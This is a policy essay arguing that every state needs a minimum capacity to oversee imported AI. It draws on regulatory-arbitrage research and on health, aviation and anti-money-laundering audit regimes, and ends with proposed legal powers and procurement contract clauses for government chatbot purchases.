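Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to wherever the rules are weakest. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of United Nations University, warns in the university's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (March 2026) that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to less restrictive places, but he gives no example of one that has. Guterres, too, has said that the world cannot afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety". There is little direct evidence from AI, so it helps to look at industries where researchers have studied the question for longer.

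#### What other industries did

Pollution is the classic case. If strict environmental rules drove factories abroad, polluting industries would gather in countries with weak rules. Saleem and Gozgor's *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated* (ProMarket, 2026) reports that research has found mixed and often small effects. They studied South Asia's trade with rich countries, where one would expect a clear effect. South Asia's exports had shifted towards some polluting goods, but the apparent link with regulation weakened when they examined individual industries.

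Compliance is usually a small part of a firm's costs, which helps explain the result. IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions* adds that firms may still put new investment in places with laxer rules, so counting factories that close and move would miss part of the effect. Technology and finance companies can also relocate more easily than a steelworks can.

Evidence from banking supports the argument more strongly. Houston, Lin and Ma, in *Regulatory arbitrage and international bank flows*, found strong evidence that banks had transferred funds to markets with fewer regulations. Frame, Mihov and Sanz, in *Foreign Investment, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Risk of U.S. Banking Organizations*, found that American banks were more likely to have subsidiaries in countries with weaker regulation and supervision, and that these location choices were associated with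 greater risk to the financial system.

Yet where the money went depended on more than weak rules. Houston and colleagues found that the effect was significantly stronger when the receiving country was a developed one that protected property and creditors well. A poor state with no AI law and unreliable courts would therefore be an unlikely haven. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015) also concludes that the evidence on bank takeovers fits a benign explanation better than a race to the bottom.

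Supervision may be able to reduce the problem. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, published an analysis of how many large international loans banks made through subsidiaries in countries with laxer capital rules than the parent bank's own. The share of such loans peaked in 2008 and then fell significantly, possibly because governments tightened rules and enforcement after the financial crisis.

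Cryptocurrency sales are perhaps the closest comparison to a small software project, because they need few staff and little equipment. In July 2017 the American securities regulator made clear that many "initial coin offerings", in which a venture raises money by selling digital tokens, could fall under securities law. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) compares the number of offerings in eight regions from 2014 to 2021. After adjusting for the worldwide boom, it finds that Europe gained about 14 more offerings a month than the other regions following the announcement.

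This is consistent with a move away from American rules but does not prove it. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the cause, and their main comparison is between Europe and all other regions combined, so it does not track offerings that left the United States. Some European countries had also published clear guidance, so issuers may have been looking for clear rules as much as weak ones.

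#### Whether AI developers would move

Frontier AI training is hard to move abroad because it depends on large amounts of hardware. According to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a company that wanted to escape American control would have to move millions of chips as well as its staff, money and models. The president could use export controls to keep the chips in the country and emergency powers to freeze the transactions, without asking Congress. A company that left without its chips would struggle to replace them, because manufacturers depend on American equipment and software.

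Smaller firms do move, but regulation is rarely the only reason. Computer Weekly reports that AI start-ups are leaving Norway because of both high taxes and European regulation. Gelato said it was moving to Sweden because of tax, and it can hardly have been escaping European AI law, since Sweden is in the European Union. The robotics company 1X blamed tax rules that made it hard to hire foreign engineers when it left for Silicon Valley. Location has other attractions too. Hong, Hsu and Subramanian (2024) tested whether AI founders move for access to investors, specialists and other firms' knowledge.

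Companies can weaken a law by threatening to leave, even if none do. PYMNTS reports that more than 300 business leaders in Colorado argued that regulation was pushing companies out, and that legislators have tried to scale back the state's 2024 AI law after months of opposition from technology firms. A chamber of commerce report counted 98 companies associated with lost jobs, but the figure comes from a business group and includes firms that chose another site from the start. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes similar warnings from OpenAI that regulatory arbitrage would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. If Redwood Research is right, the largest American developers could not carry out their threat to leave.

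So the claim that governments give way under pressure is easier to defend than the claim that frontier developers will flee. In either case, the problem is mostly a lack of political will in rich countries, which training more officials in countries such as Malawi would not change. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, suggest that the United States itself invited firms to relocate when it withdrew safety requirements in January 2025.

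If the worry is that states will compete by offering lax rules, the remedy is a baseline among the states that host developers, with some way to assure each that the others will comply. Barrett contrasts two environmental treaties. Once enough countries had joined, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, used trade sanctions against those that stayed out or broke the rules. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change set limits for only 38 rich countries and gave more than 150 others a reason to leave the work to them. Anomaly adds that ozone-damaging chemicals had cheap substitutes, while cutting greenhouse gases was expensive. Trade sanctions might work for AI safety rules that cost developers little, but they would be much harder to agree on for rules that delayed a profitable model.

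The argument does apply to poorer states in one respect. A small group that removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and sells access to it can work almost anywhere, much like the sellers of tokens. Each state therefore needs at least the legal power to stop such a service on its territory.

### Protecting a state's own people

1. A state has a duty to protect people on its territory from serious harm, including harm from imported products.
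2. Imported AI systems can cause such harm, and neither their developers nor foreign governments will reliably prevent it.
3. Preventing it requires the state to find out what is in use, test it, set conditions on it and respond when it fails.
4. Therefore every state should have at least these four abilities.

Few governments would deny that they have a duty to protect civilians from AI threats. Guterres called this governments' "first responsibility", and states already accept a similar duty for medicines and food. The duty does not depend on whether anyone abroad benefits, or on whether a dangerous model could end up in a neighbouring country.

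Developers have reasons to make their products safe, but they cannot test for every place where people will use them. A 2024 brief for T20 Brasil, the think-tank group attached to Brazil's G20 presidency, gives the example of São Paulo, which used facial recognition and predictive policing tools from the United States despite concerns that they could worsen racial discrimination. Brazilian officials were better placed than the American developers to know whom the police already stopped most often. Safeguards can also work less well in some languages. An importing state may be the only government with both the authority and the local knowledge to find such faults.

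This is a good argument for a minimum in every state, but it does not show that the minimum should be shared, because each government could decide for itself what its people need. The reasons for sharing are practical. States that want the same abilities can split the cost of building them, and a common list makes it harder for a government or donor to claim that publishing a strategy is enough to protect people. Some governments will still ask why anyone else should define the list.

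#### Scarce officials

The most serious objection is that poor states have better uses for the few technical people they employ, such as connecting schools to the internet instead of testing chatbots. T20 Brasil argues that for developing countries, misuse of AI may be less of a risk than "missed use". Its brief cites an IMF estimate that a 10% rise in internet access in sub-Saharan Africa could add as much as four percentage points to income per person.

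Safety work therefore takes those officials away from other work, and whether it is worth doing depends on how many people use the system. Suppose, with invented figures, that a medical chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 conversations. If 500 patients each use it once a month, it will give about one dangerous answer every two months, and the ministry's only data engineer may do more good by repairing the patient records system. With 500,000 patients, there will be about 500 dangerous answers a month, and few other tasks would do as much good as a few weeks of testing.

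Under a sensible minimum, a state's work would grow with its use of AI. A state that has bought very little AI would need the power to stop a product and somebody to receive reports, and it would add tests as its ministries came to depend on particular systems. It would need to start before its first purchase, because its citizens can already download chatbots. People who already check medicines, buy software or handle cyberattacks could do much of this work at less cost than a new agency.

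Spending on governance need not reduce spending on adoption, either. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) recommends that indebted governments improve governance and help businesses use AI productively, because they have little room for costly industrial policies. The paper uses "governance" to mean more than AI safety, so this is only indirect support. But it suggests that the money for a testing officer would often otherwise go to an expensive attempt to build a national AI industry, which is much easier to give up than a doctor or a teacher.

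#### Rules that come too early

Another worry is that states will regulate before they understand the technology and so delay useful products. In Kenya, for example, a draft bill would have required AI companies to buy a costly government licence before they released a model, and local start-ups protested that it would stifle them. T20 Brasil sides with the start-ups and notes that large American companies had promoted the same idea, which would benefit them as established firms.

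Europe provides more evidence. The FII Institute (2026), a Saudi-based foundation that runs investment conferences, cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of developers in the European Union and Britain reported delayed launches, and a third had removed features to comply with rules. Lancieri and colleagues also note that Meta and Apple cited legal uncertainty when they delayed or withheld AI models in Europe.

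These figures need care because the FII Institute uses them in an opinion piece against heavy regulation, the firms were describing their own burdens, and the result combines the European Union with Britain, which has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. A survey of delays also cannot show whether the delayed products were unsafe. In environmental policy, IZA World of Labor finds that the benefits of regulation appear much larger than the costs of compliance, and that the health gains may be even greater in developing countries. There is no comparable evidence for AI, so nobody can yet make that claim about AI rules.

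Still, small countries should take seriously the risk that companies will withdraw. In the model by Lancieri and colleagues, a company that faces a new rule can comply, evade it or leave the market. A company that leaves the European Union gives up hundreds of millions of customers, but it might leave Barbados to avoid even a minor requirement. A small country would therefore do better to ask suppliers for the evidence they already prepare for larger markets than to invent its own requirements.

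This objection is much stronger against a baseline of detailed rules than against a baseline of capacities. A state can have the four abilities without licensing every model. A ministry can test the chatbot it is about to buy and still leave a local entrepreneur free to experiment with a translation app. An early law that sets detailed technical requirements may soon be out of date, but an official who can run new tests will remain useful however models change.

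### Tests and reports that other states can use

1. Governments that want to act together on AI risks need to use each other's evidence.
2. This requires common terms and formats, and people in each country who can produce and read the evidence.
3. Many states lack one or both.
4. Therefore states need a shared minimum before they can cooperate.

Governments do not always need common definitions and methods before they can cooperate. One government can call another about a dangerous model without first agreeing on what counts as an AI incident. Common methods often develop through cooperation. Lancieri and colleagues point to merger control, where countries brought their review rules closer together through the OECD and the International Competition Network because one country's veto could block an international deal.

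Compatibility becomes more valuable as more states take part. The UN's 193 members would need 18,528 agreements if each pair had to agree separately on how to read each other's test results. A common format would make nearly all of those agreements unnecessary. It would also help small firms. Marwala points out that large multinationals can afford lawyers and compliance staff for dozens of different regimes, while start-ups often cannot. With a common format, a Kenyan company that sells a health app at home and in four neighbouring countries could prepare one set of documents instead of five.

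Governments have begun to discuss the least they would need to agree on for their national systems to work together. At the Geneva dialogue in July 2026, Costa Rica suggested a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, according to Chatham House. It would include shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation and incident reports that different national systems can exchange. Another speaker, in a session transcribed by the United Nations, asked for "minimum practical compatibility" and warned against confusing it with uniform regulation. A testing standard that required fast connections and plenty of computing power would exclude many of the states it was supposed to bring in. In 2025, 5G networks covered 70% of people in Asia and the Pacific but only 12% in Africa, and Africa attracted 3% of the world's investment in data centres in 2024.

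Marwala would go further by having countries accept each other's safety certificates. Developers would keep a "governance passport", an auditable record of how they trained, tested and monitored a model. This could save a small state a lot of work, though some governments will suspect that the passport is a new barrier to their own firms. The scheme also depends on certificates being trustworthy. If the issuing country has no competent testers, countries that recognise its certificates will repeat its mistakes, and an importing state with no expertise cannot tell a good certificate from a bad one.

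Compatible paperwork therefore cannot replace a capacity baseline. Full compatibility is also unlikely soon. Lancieri and colleagues expect countries to guard their independence over computing power and training data, and to cooperate only where they gain from it. Incident reports seem to be one of the easier places to start, since a government can report that a chatbot recommended the wrong dose without giving up control of its laws. That report can help a clinic in Nairobi only if it identifies the model and version, and if someone in Kenya has the job of reading it.

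## How health, aviation and finance set minimum national capacity

States already accept a minimum national capacity in at least three fields. They must be able to contain disease outbreaks, oversee aviation safety, and stop criminals from moving money through their banks. The systems that set these minimums are the closest precedents for a capacity baseline in AI safety, and all three have run long enough for researchers to study whether they work.

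| | Health | Aviation | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | International Health Regulations | Chicago Convention and its annexes | Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force |
| Legally binding? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who checks | The state itself, plus an outside team if invited | Auditors from a UN agency | Experts from other countries |
| Strongest response to a shortfall | Recommendations | Public safety warning | Public blacklist |

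### Health: self-reports and invited evaluators

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states, including all 194 members of the World Health Organization (WHO), according to *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (2025). Each state must build and maintain the ability to prevent, detect and respond to threats to public health. WHO divides this ability into 15 core capacities, among them laboratories, disease surveillance, communication with the public, and health controls at ports and airports.

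Governments first assess themselves. Article 54 of the Regulations requires them to report on their capacities every year, as WHO's *IHR States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Reporting* explains. The global average for 2024 was 64%, and Timor-Leste gave itself 51%, according to WHO. The scores for individual capacities are more useful than the overall score because they show a government and its donors where to start. Timor-Leste gave itself 73% for communicating risks to the public but only 20% for handling chemical accidents.

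A state can also volunteer for a Joint External Evaluation (JEE). Local experts score the country, and then a visiting team of specialists and officials from peer countries makes its own assessment. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality*, describe a tool with 49 indicators, each on a five-point scale:

1. No capacity
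2. Limited capacity
3. Developed capacity
4. Demonstrated capacity
5. Sustainable capacity

By the end of 2021, 113 countries had been through the process. The Regulations set no penalty for a low score. Governments can use the evaluation to draw up a national action plan, and WHO offers help with the work. For example, it helped Solomon Islands' health ministry run its annual self-assessment workshop, according to the Solomon Islands Government. WHO (2026) reports that its free online courses cover 116 health topics in 25 languages and that users played them more than 280,000 times in 2025. The number of plays is a poor measure of how many officials learned to do something new.

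Most countries still fall short. In an early set of 55 evaluations, the median score was below 4 on 43 of 48 indicators, according to *Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation*. Lee and colleagues found an average of 2.7 across 96 countries. Self-reported scores are also unstable. The Western Pacific average rose from 68% in 2021 to 72% in 2022, then fell to 66% in 2023, according to *Progress on International Health Regulations core capacities in the Western Pacific Region*. The numbers of laboratories and trained staff seldom change that quickly, so part of the change probably reflects how strictly governments scored themselves.

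### Aviation: audits and published scores

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited states' safety oversight since 1999. Its auditors do not check an airline's engines. They check whether the state has inspectors who do, and what happens when those inspectors find a fault. ICAO divides the work into eight critical elements:

1. Aviation laws
2. Detailed operating regulations
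3. An authority with the powers and resources to enforce them
4. Qualified technical staff
5. Guidance and tools for those staff
6. Licensing and certification of pilots, airlines and airports
7. Continuing inspection of licence holders
8. Resolution of the safety problems that inspectors find

The first five set up an oversight system, and the last three are the work it exists to do. Auditors turn the elements into several hundred questions and mark each answer satisfactory or not. The result is a score for "effective implementation":

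score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

ICAO scores each state by the percentage of applicable audit questions it answers satisfactorily, so a state with 350 satisfactory answers to 500 questions scores 70%. Anyone can look up a country's score in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* and compare it with the global average, which was about 68% at the end of 2024 (ICAO, 2025). By then the agency had audited 187 of its 193 members, and 54 of those audited scored below 60%.

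A percentage can hide a dangerous gap, because a state may do well on paperwork and badly on inspections. ICAO therefore separately declares a "significant safety concern" when a state lets a licence holder operate without meeting the minimum requirements and so creates an immediate risk. At the end of 2024, nine such concerns remained open in six states, including Russia and much poorer countries such as Liberia.

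States that fall short must draw up a corrective action plan, and ICAO can send a team to check whether they have carried it out. Nigeria scored 70.12% in a 2023 audit, and a team returned in April 2026 to gather evidence of corrections, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports that the new score was 91.45%.

In aviation, the pressure to meet minimum standards comes from other countries. Under the Chicago Convention, a state has to recognise another's licences and airworthiness certificates only if the requirements for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum standards. The American regulator also assesses foreign aviation authorities itself, and if one fails, it bars that country's airlines from adding routes to the United States.

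Small states can share the work of safety oversight. The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority does it for five countries, including Antigua and Barbuda, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and ICAO sends its missions to that one body. States also lend experts to ICAO. In 2022–24, 31 states, including Chad, Mauritania and Togo, lent it auditors for short periods, and the states audited included the United States, Canada and China. Officials from poor countries can therefore help audit rich ones and bring the experience home.

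Scores have improved over the past decade. Qualified staff had the largest gain of any element, with the average rising by 14.7 percentage points. But a state's score can also fall. When ICAO compared audits from 2022–24 with earlier results, scores had risen in 25 cases, by an average of 11 points, and fallen in 17 cases, by an average of 17 points.

### Finance: peer evaluation and public lists

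The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Under its 40 Recommendations, governments should, among other things, make these activities crimes, require banks to identify their customers, and set up an office that receives reports of suspicious payments. The Recommendations are not a treaty, but they reach almost every country because the FATF works with regional bodies in a network of more than 200 jurisdictions and observers.

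In a FATF mutual evaluation, experts from other countries check a country's laws against the Recommendations and assess whether those laws have any effect. The current round puts more weight on results (FATF, 2025). Each country also receives a list of the main improvements it must make within three years (FATF, 2026).

The FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. Countries on the "grey list" agree to an action plan with deadlines and accept closer monitoring. The "black list" is for the worst cases and contains only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF asks all countries to treat business with Myanmar as high-risk and to take countermeasures against North Korea and Iran, such as keeping out their banks. In October 2026 it took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list, according to Finanssivalvonta's *International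 cooperation* (2026), a summary from Finland's financial supervisor. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) had previously listed 22 countries, so 18 remain.

Evaluators monitoring Nepal, for example, found that it had made meaningful progress on only nine of its 15 required actions, according to The Himalayan Times' *The FATF grey list*. They said that prosecutions had produced weak results and that the authorities had confiscated too few criminal assets.

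#### What listing costs

Less capital flows into countries on the FATF's grey list, even though the FATF does not ask other countries to apply special checks to them and tells banks not to cut off whole classes of customers. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates the effect using machine learning. The law firm White & Case, in *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, reports the result as an average fall in capital inflows of 7.6% of GDP.

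Lagarda and Verastegui Lira (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a much smaller effect, a fall in inflows of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $20 billion a year, that would mean $65–130 million less each quarter. Such a fall can leave businesses and governments short of credit, though national income does not necessarily fall by the same amount.

The smaller estimate is safer to use because listed countries already have weak controls, so investors might have been leaving anyway. Lagarda and Verastegui Lira partly addressed this problem by measuring the change just after the FATF published its decisions, and they found a similar drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. According to *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), many earlier studies found an effect on only a few indicators or countries, or no convincing effect.

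Lagarda and Verastegui Lira found that only 40–70% of the lost inflows returned after a country repaired its system and left the list, perhaps because foreign banks were slow to resume the relationships they had ended with local ones. Poorer countries can least afford this loss. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, once counted 11 sub-Saharan African countries on the list and warned of the particular risk to those that rely on foreign aid and investment. At least five of them have since left.

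### Whether high scores mean better protection

COVID-19 tested the health scores, and the first results reflected poorly on them. Lee and colleagues note that the United States had a JEE score of 82% in 2016 and Bangladesh 46%, yet the American death rate from COVID-19 was four times higher. Americans are much older on average, and the disease mostly killed old people, so a fair comparison has to adjust for age and other differences.

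*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) made such adjustments for 177 countries. Neither JEE scores nor the Global Health Security Index, an independent ranking of how well countries can handle outbreaks, had a meaningful relationship with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted one another more. If that relationship was causal, raising such trust everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented 40% of infections.

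Joint External Evaluation (JEE) scores track deaths from familiar infectious diseases better than deaths from COVID-19. In *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022) compared 91 countries and found that each additional percentage point on the JEE was associated with about 3% fewer deaths from infectious diseases in 2019, after adjusting for wealth, age and access to health care. Higher scores were not associated with fewer COVID-19 deaths at three, six or twelve months into the pandemic.

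One possible explanation is that well-prepared countries counted their dead more completely. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated that high-income countries reported 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa 9%. After they adjusted for under-reporting and age, a 10% higher score on the Global Health Security Index was associated with 16% fewer deaths in the first 100 days. By 300 days the association was smaller and less certain.

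Under-counting cannot be the whole explanation, because Bollyky and colleagues also corrected for it, with estimates from the same research institute, and still found no relationship. The two studies covered different periods and adjusted for different factors. Ledesma and colleagues looked at the early months, when a country's existing laboratories and plans may have mattered most. One member of the Ledesma team also works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index.

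Wealth may account for much of the remaining effect. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared deaths from all causes in 59 countries with the number expected from earlier years. Countries with higher scores had fewer extra deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship weakened when the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. A high score may mostly identify a rich country with effective institutions, which would have coped better regardless of its score. The sample also leaned towards richer countries, because few poor ones publish complete monthly death records.

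Jain and colleagues suggest that the JEE missed so much because it concentrates on whether policies, procedures and systems exist, and much less on their quality or how fast a country can expand them. In April 2020 the United States was approaching four million COVID-19 tests, while Nigeria had done fewer than 7,000. A score based on whether a country has a working laboratory cannot capture that difference.

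Fatal aviation accidents have fallen since the audits began, even though traffic has grown. ICAO compared the actual number with a projection based on the lowest accident rate of 1975–99 and found far fewer accidents than projected. ICAO partly credits the audits, along with other work by governments and the industry. The comparison cannot separate these causes, and it does not test whether countries with higher scores have fewer crashes.

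The problem is even harder in finance because nobody can observe how much money criminals launder. Studies of grey-listing measure what it costs a country, but they don't establish whether the reforms that get a country off the list make laundering harder.

### Institutions that exist only on paper

A state can pass the laws and create the agencies that evaluators look for and still be unable to do the work they are meant to do. The development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call this isomorphic mimicry, which means adopting the form of a successful institution without its function. The idea comes from biology, where some harmless snakes are safer because they look like venomous ones.

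An agency can look more capable than it is without anyone intending to deceive. Donors and monitors can see a new law much more easily than a good inspection, so they reward the law. Once the agency has satisfied them, it has less reason to learn to do its job. An AI readiness index that gives points for publishing a strategy creates the same incentive.

ICAO's results are what one would expect if this were common. The global average is lowest for fixing safety problems (57%) and second-lowest for continuing inspection (63%). ICAO reports its main gains of the past decade among the first five elements, which set up the system. Inspecting is also harder than legislating, so the gap does not prove that any state is pretending. But because of the gap, an evaluator who reads only the laws will overestimate what a state can do.

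Self-reporting is the weakest way to detect mimicry, because the ministry that wrote the procedure also scores it. But it is cheap, and it requires someone to go through the whole list every year. Some governments are also frank about their shortcomings, as Solomon Islands was when it gave itself 50%.

Outside evaluators can do better if they ask for evidence that a state uses its laws and procedures. *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports that ICAO trained more than 110 auditors in 2026 to tell the "formal existence of processes" from their meaningful application. An auditor can pick one unsafe airport from the records and trace who found the fault, what the authority ordered, and whether anyone went back to check. Finance evaluators similarly look at convictions and confiscated assets, which is how they found that Nepal's laws were producing few results.

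A drill, such as a call about a fictional outbreak, tests the institution directly, but staff may practise for one kind of emergency and neglect the rest.

Sanctions give a government a reason to improve, but also a reason to look better than it is, so they need strong checks to detect whether it has improved. The FATF, for example, sends a team to a country before removing it from the grey list. States can weaken audits by postponing them, and governments asked to postpone about 30% of ICAO's security audits in 2022–24. For safety audits, ICAO can now respond to a postponement by formally demanding information and, if necessary, issuing a safety concern.

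### What carries over to AI

The structure of aviation's questions is the most useful thing to borrow. An evaluator could ask a health ministry which AI system it last tested, what faults it found and what the supplier changed as a result. A state with an impressive AI law but no testers would be unable to answer. A small office that had tested one chatbot properly would do well, as would a state that relied on a regional body, as the five Caribbean countries do for aviation.

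Aviation's audit timetable would be too slow for AI. ICAO completed 36 full safety audits in three years, and at that rate it would need more than 15 years to re-audit all 187 states it has audited. Runways and aircraft change slowly enough that an old result keeps some value, although ICAO is considering whether to set an age limit. AI developers, however, replace their models within months. A state that proved in 2026 that it could test a text chatbot might be unable by 2028 to test an agent that books appointments and makes payments.

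An AI baseline should therefore measure whether a state can get a new system tested within a few weeks, rather than whether it has mastered a particular test. Evaluators would also need to check states more often and less thoroughly. A short annual self-report, with a surprise drill for a random selection of states, would cost much less than full audits and give states less time to prepare just for the evaluation.

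Licensing is a bigger difference between these sectors and AI. An aviation authority knows every airline it oversees, because none may fly without its certificate, and it can ground any that are unsafe. Financial supervisors have similar power over banks. Most states don't license AI developers, and a clinic can start using a foreign chatbot without telling anyone, so licensing and inspection, the sixth and seventh of ICAO's elements, have no direct equivalent for most AI systems. A state has more control over the AI its own ministries buy, and over hospitals, banks and other organisations it already licenses.

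The sanctions would also transfer badly to states that only import AI. In aviation and finance, other countries can withhold the routes that airlines want and the capital that governments want. Publicly listing states that cannot test imported chatbots would not give them more testers, and it might deter the suppliers and investors they need. Experience in finance suggests that some of that damage would last after a state had improved. WHO also publishes low scores, but it attaches no penalty and helps governments improve, which suits these states better. A list would make more sense for states that host AI developers and fail to check them, because other countries could refuse to buy those developers' products.

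The experience of COVID-19 is a reason not to trust any score of national AI safety capacity too soon. Health evaluators had decades of experience with epidemics and good records of deaths from known diseases, yet their scores were of little use in predicting how countries would cope with a new one. Governments have no comparable record of harm from AI against which to check a score. Evaluators could at least avoid the JEE's main omission by testing whether a state can scale up its response. For example, a drill in which 40 clinics report the same dangerous answer from an AI system on one morning would be more informative than a drill with a single report.

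## A responsible body, legal powers and conditions of purchase

If 40 clinics report in one morning that a chatbot gave the same dangerous answer, somebody has to receive the reports and have the authority to stop the chatbot. The first component of a capacity baseline is therefore a modest amount of law and administration, and the conditions a government sets when it buys AI. The minimum proposed here draws partly on the Council of Europe's AI convention and partly on a stalled Kenyan bill.

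### The least a state needs in law

Every state needs a named body responsible for handling AI failures. Without one, a nurse's report of a failure can pass from the health ministry to the data protection office to the telecoms regulator, and each can reasonably assume that another will deal with it. The body needs a head, a public address and a legal duty to act on the reports it receives, but it does not need to be new. A government could give the job to its medicines regulator or cybersecurity agency, with two or three staff at the start, and leave a separate AI agency for later.

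Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, which Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored in 2026, shows how quickly an AI regulator's job can grow. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) lists 16 functions for a new AI Commissioner, including audits, complaints, research, public education and fair access to AI infrastructure. The Commissioner would need a relevant master's degree, ten years' experience in a field such as data protection, and ten years in management. Few people in a small state would qualify. Such a state would get more use from the bill's provision letting the Commissioner delegate powers to an existing regulator. For example, the regulator that licenses clinics could also oversee the chatbots they use.

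The responsible body has to know where the government uses AI, so it needs a register. This can be a spreadsheet with one row per system, listing the ministry, purpose, supplier, model and version, and the official who can switch the system off. When a developer discloses a fault in a model, the body can then identify the affected ministries the same day instead of writing to every ministry. Systems that influence medical care, benefits, policing or tax should go in first. The register is worth publishing later, since patients and journalists may spot systems that officials left out. Kenya's bill would have created a public register of high-risk systems, including those of county governments. A register of private companies' AI can wait until after the government's register is published.

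The office also needs the power to demand information from ministries and their suppliers within a fixed time, and to suspend a particular use of a system while it investigates. Otherwise, patients could keep receiving a defective system's advice for the months it might take to prove the defect. A mistaken suspension can also hurt people, so an order should expire after perhaps 30 days unless the office renews it and gives its reasons, and the supplier should be able to appeal.

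Kenya's Commissioner could have inspected premises and systems, demanded information, summoned witnesses, issued enforcement notices and imposed fines. The digest lists no express power of suspension. An enforcement notice might have the same effect, but an official who must act within hours should not have to argue that point with the supplier's lawyers.

Licences, large fines and criminal offences can wait. Under the Kenyan bill, a developer who failed to assess a system's effect on jobs would have faced the same maximum penalty as someone who deployed a banned system: five million shillings (roughly $39,000), two years in prison, or both. A new office with three staff could not apply such penalties consistently, and the threat might frighten off the local firms it needs to hear from.

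People harmed by an AI system need a route to redress. The minimum is a free way to complain and, where a system has helped decide something like a benefit claim, a right to have a person review the case. Complaints also reveal faults that officials' own tests missed. Courts can handle compensation at first, so special tribunals and new liability rules for AI can wait. iAfrica reports that Kenya's High Court issued an order in February 2026 after an urgent petition on the grounds that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality. Few patients could bring a case like that, so the minimum should include a free way to complain.

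Existing laws may already cover much of this. Data protection law usually governs what a supplier may do with patients' records, consumer law covers false claims about a product, and negligence law can provide compensation. A government could ask its lawyers to identify which law applies to each of ten plausible AI failures, and who enforces it. Gaps are likely in cases such as a free chatbot that gives bad medical advice but stores no personal data, because there may be no sale and no privacy breach. A comprehensive AI law can wait until that review has found what is missing, but if no existing law lets anyone suspend a dangerous system, the government needs to create that power immediately.

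### Why buying is often a stronger lever than regulating

A state that hosts no developers cannot order a foreign company to train its model differently, but it can set conditions before it signs a purchase contract, when the company wants the sale. Ordinary contract law lets it do this immediately. A health ministry can add a clause to its next tender, whereas Kenya's bill is still not law more than nine months after its publication. The supplier will still have a reason to comply after signing if the ministry pays in instalments and is likely to buy again.

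Countries with large markets can also set conditions for entry. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to enter markets, according to allAfrica. Such a condition would not work in a market as small as Barbados's because companies could easily leave, so a small state will usually have more influence as a customer than as a regulator.

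A government's influence as a customer covers only what it buys. A contract with the health ministry does not protect a patient who asks a free chatbot on a phone. Officials also may not know which conditions to ask for. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* lists procurement standards, evaluations and incident reporting among the things developing countries need help with. At the same meeting, Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, described the lack of oversight capacity as "one of the least-discussed AI divides".

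### Five clauses for a contract

The health ministry buying a medical chatbot could ask for the following. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Clause | What the supplier promises | What the ministry must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Test results in the buyer's languages | Results for the exact version on sale, in each language patients will use, before launch | Read the results and repeat a sample of the questions |
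| Incident notice | A warning within 24 hours of learning of a serious failure, including failures at other customers that use the same model | Have someone on duty to receive it |
| Audit access | Logs, instructions and version records for the ministry or an auditor it chooses | Know what to look for, or hire someone who does |
| Notice of model changes | 30 days' warning, with the old version available in the meantime | Repeat the tests within that time |
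| Right to stop | Suspension on demand, without a penalty or proof of fault, and return of the ministry's data | Serve patients another way |

The ministry should insist on separate test results for each language, because an average can hide poor performance in one of them. A chatbot that answers 96% of questions safely in 39 languages and 60% in a fortieth still averages 95%. The contract should also make payment depend on the results. Otherwise the supplier can still bill the ministry for a system that scores badly.

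Suppliers may resist telling one customer about another's incident. The clause can let them leave out the customer's name, since the ministry mainly needs to know the model, the version and what went wrong. Audit access is easier if the ministry keeps the conversation logs on its own servers from the start, under its own privacy rules, so that it does not have to request them when a dispute begins.

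Notice of changes makes the earlier tests worth paying for. Under the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024), states should similarly require testing, where appropriate, before a system's first use and again after a significant modification. An urgent security fix cannot wait 30 days, so the clause needs an exception letting the supplier install the fix and tell the ministry the same day.

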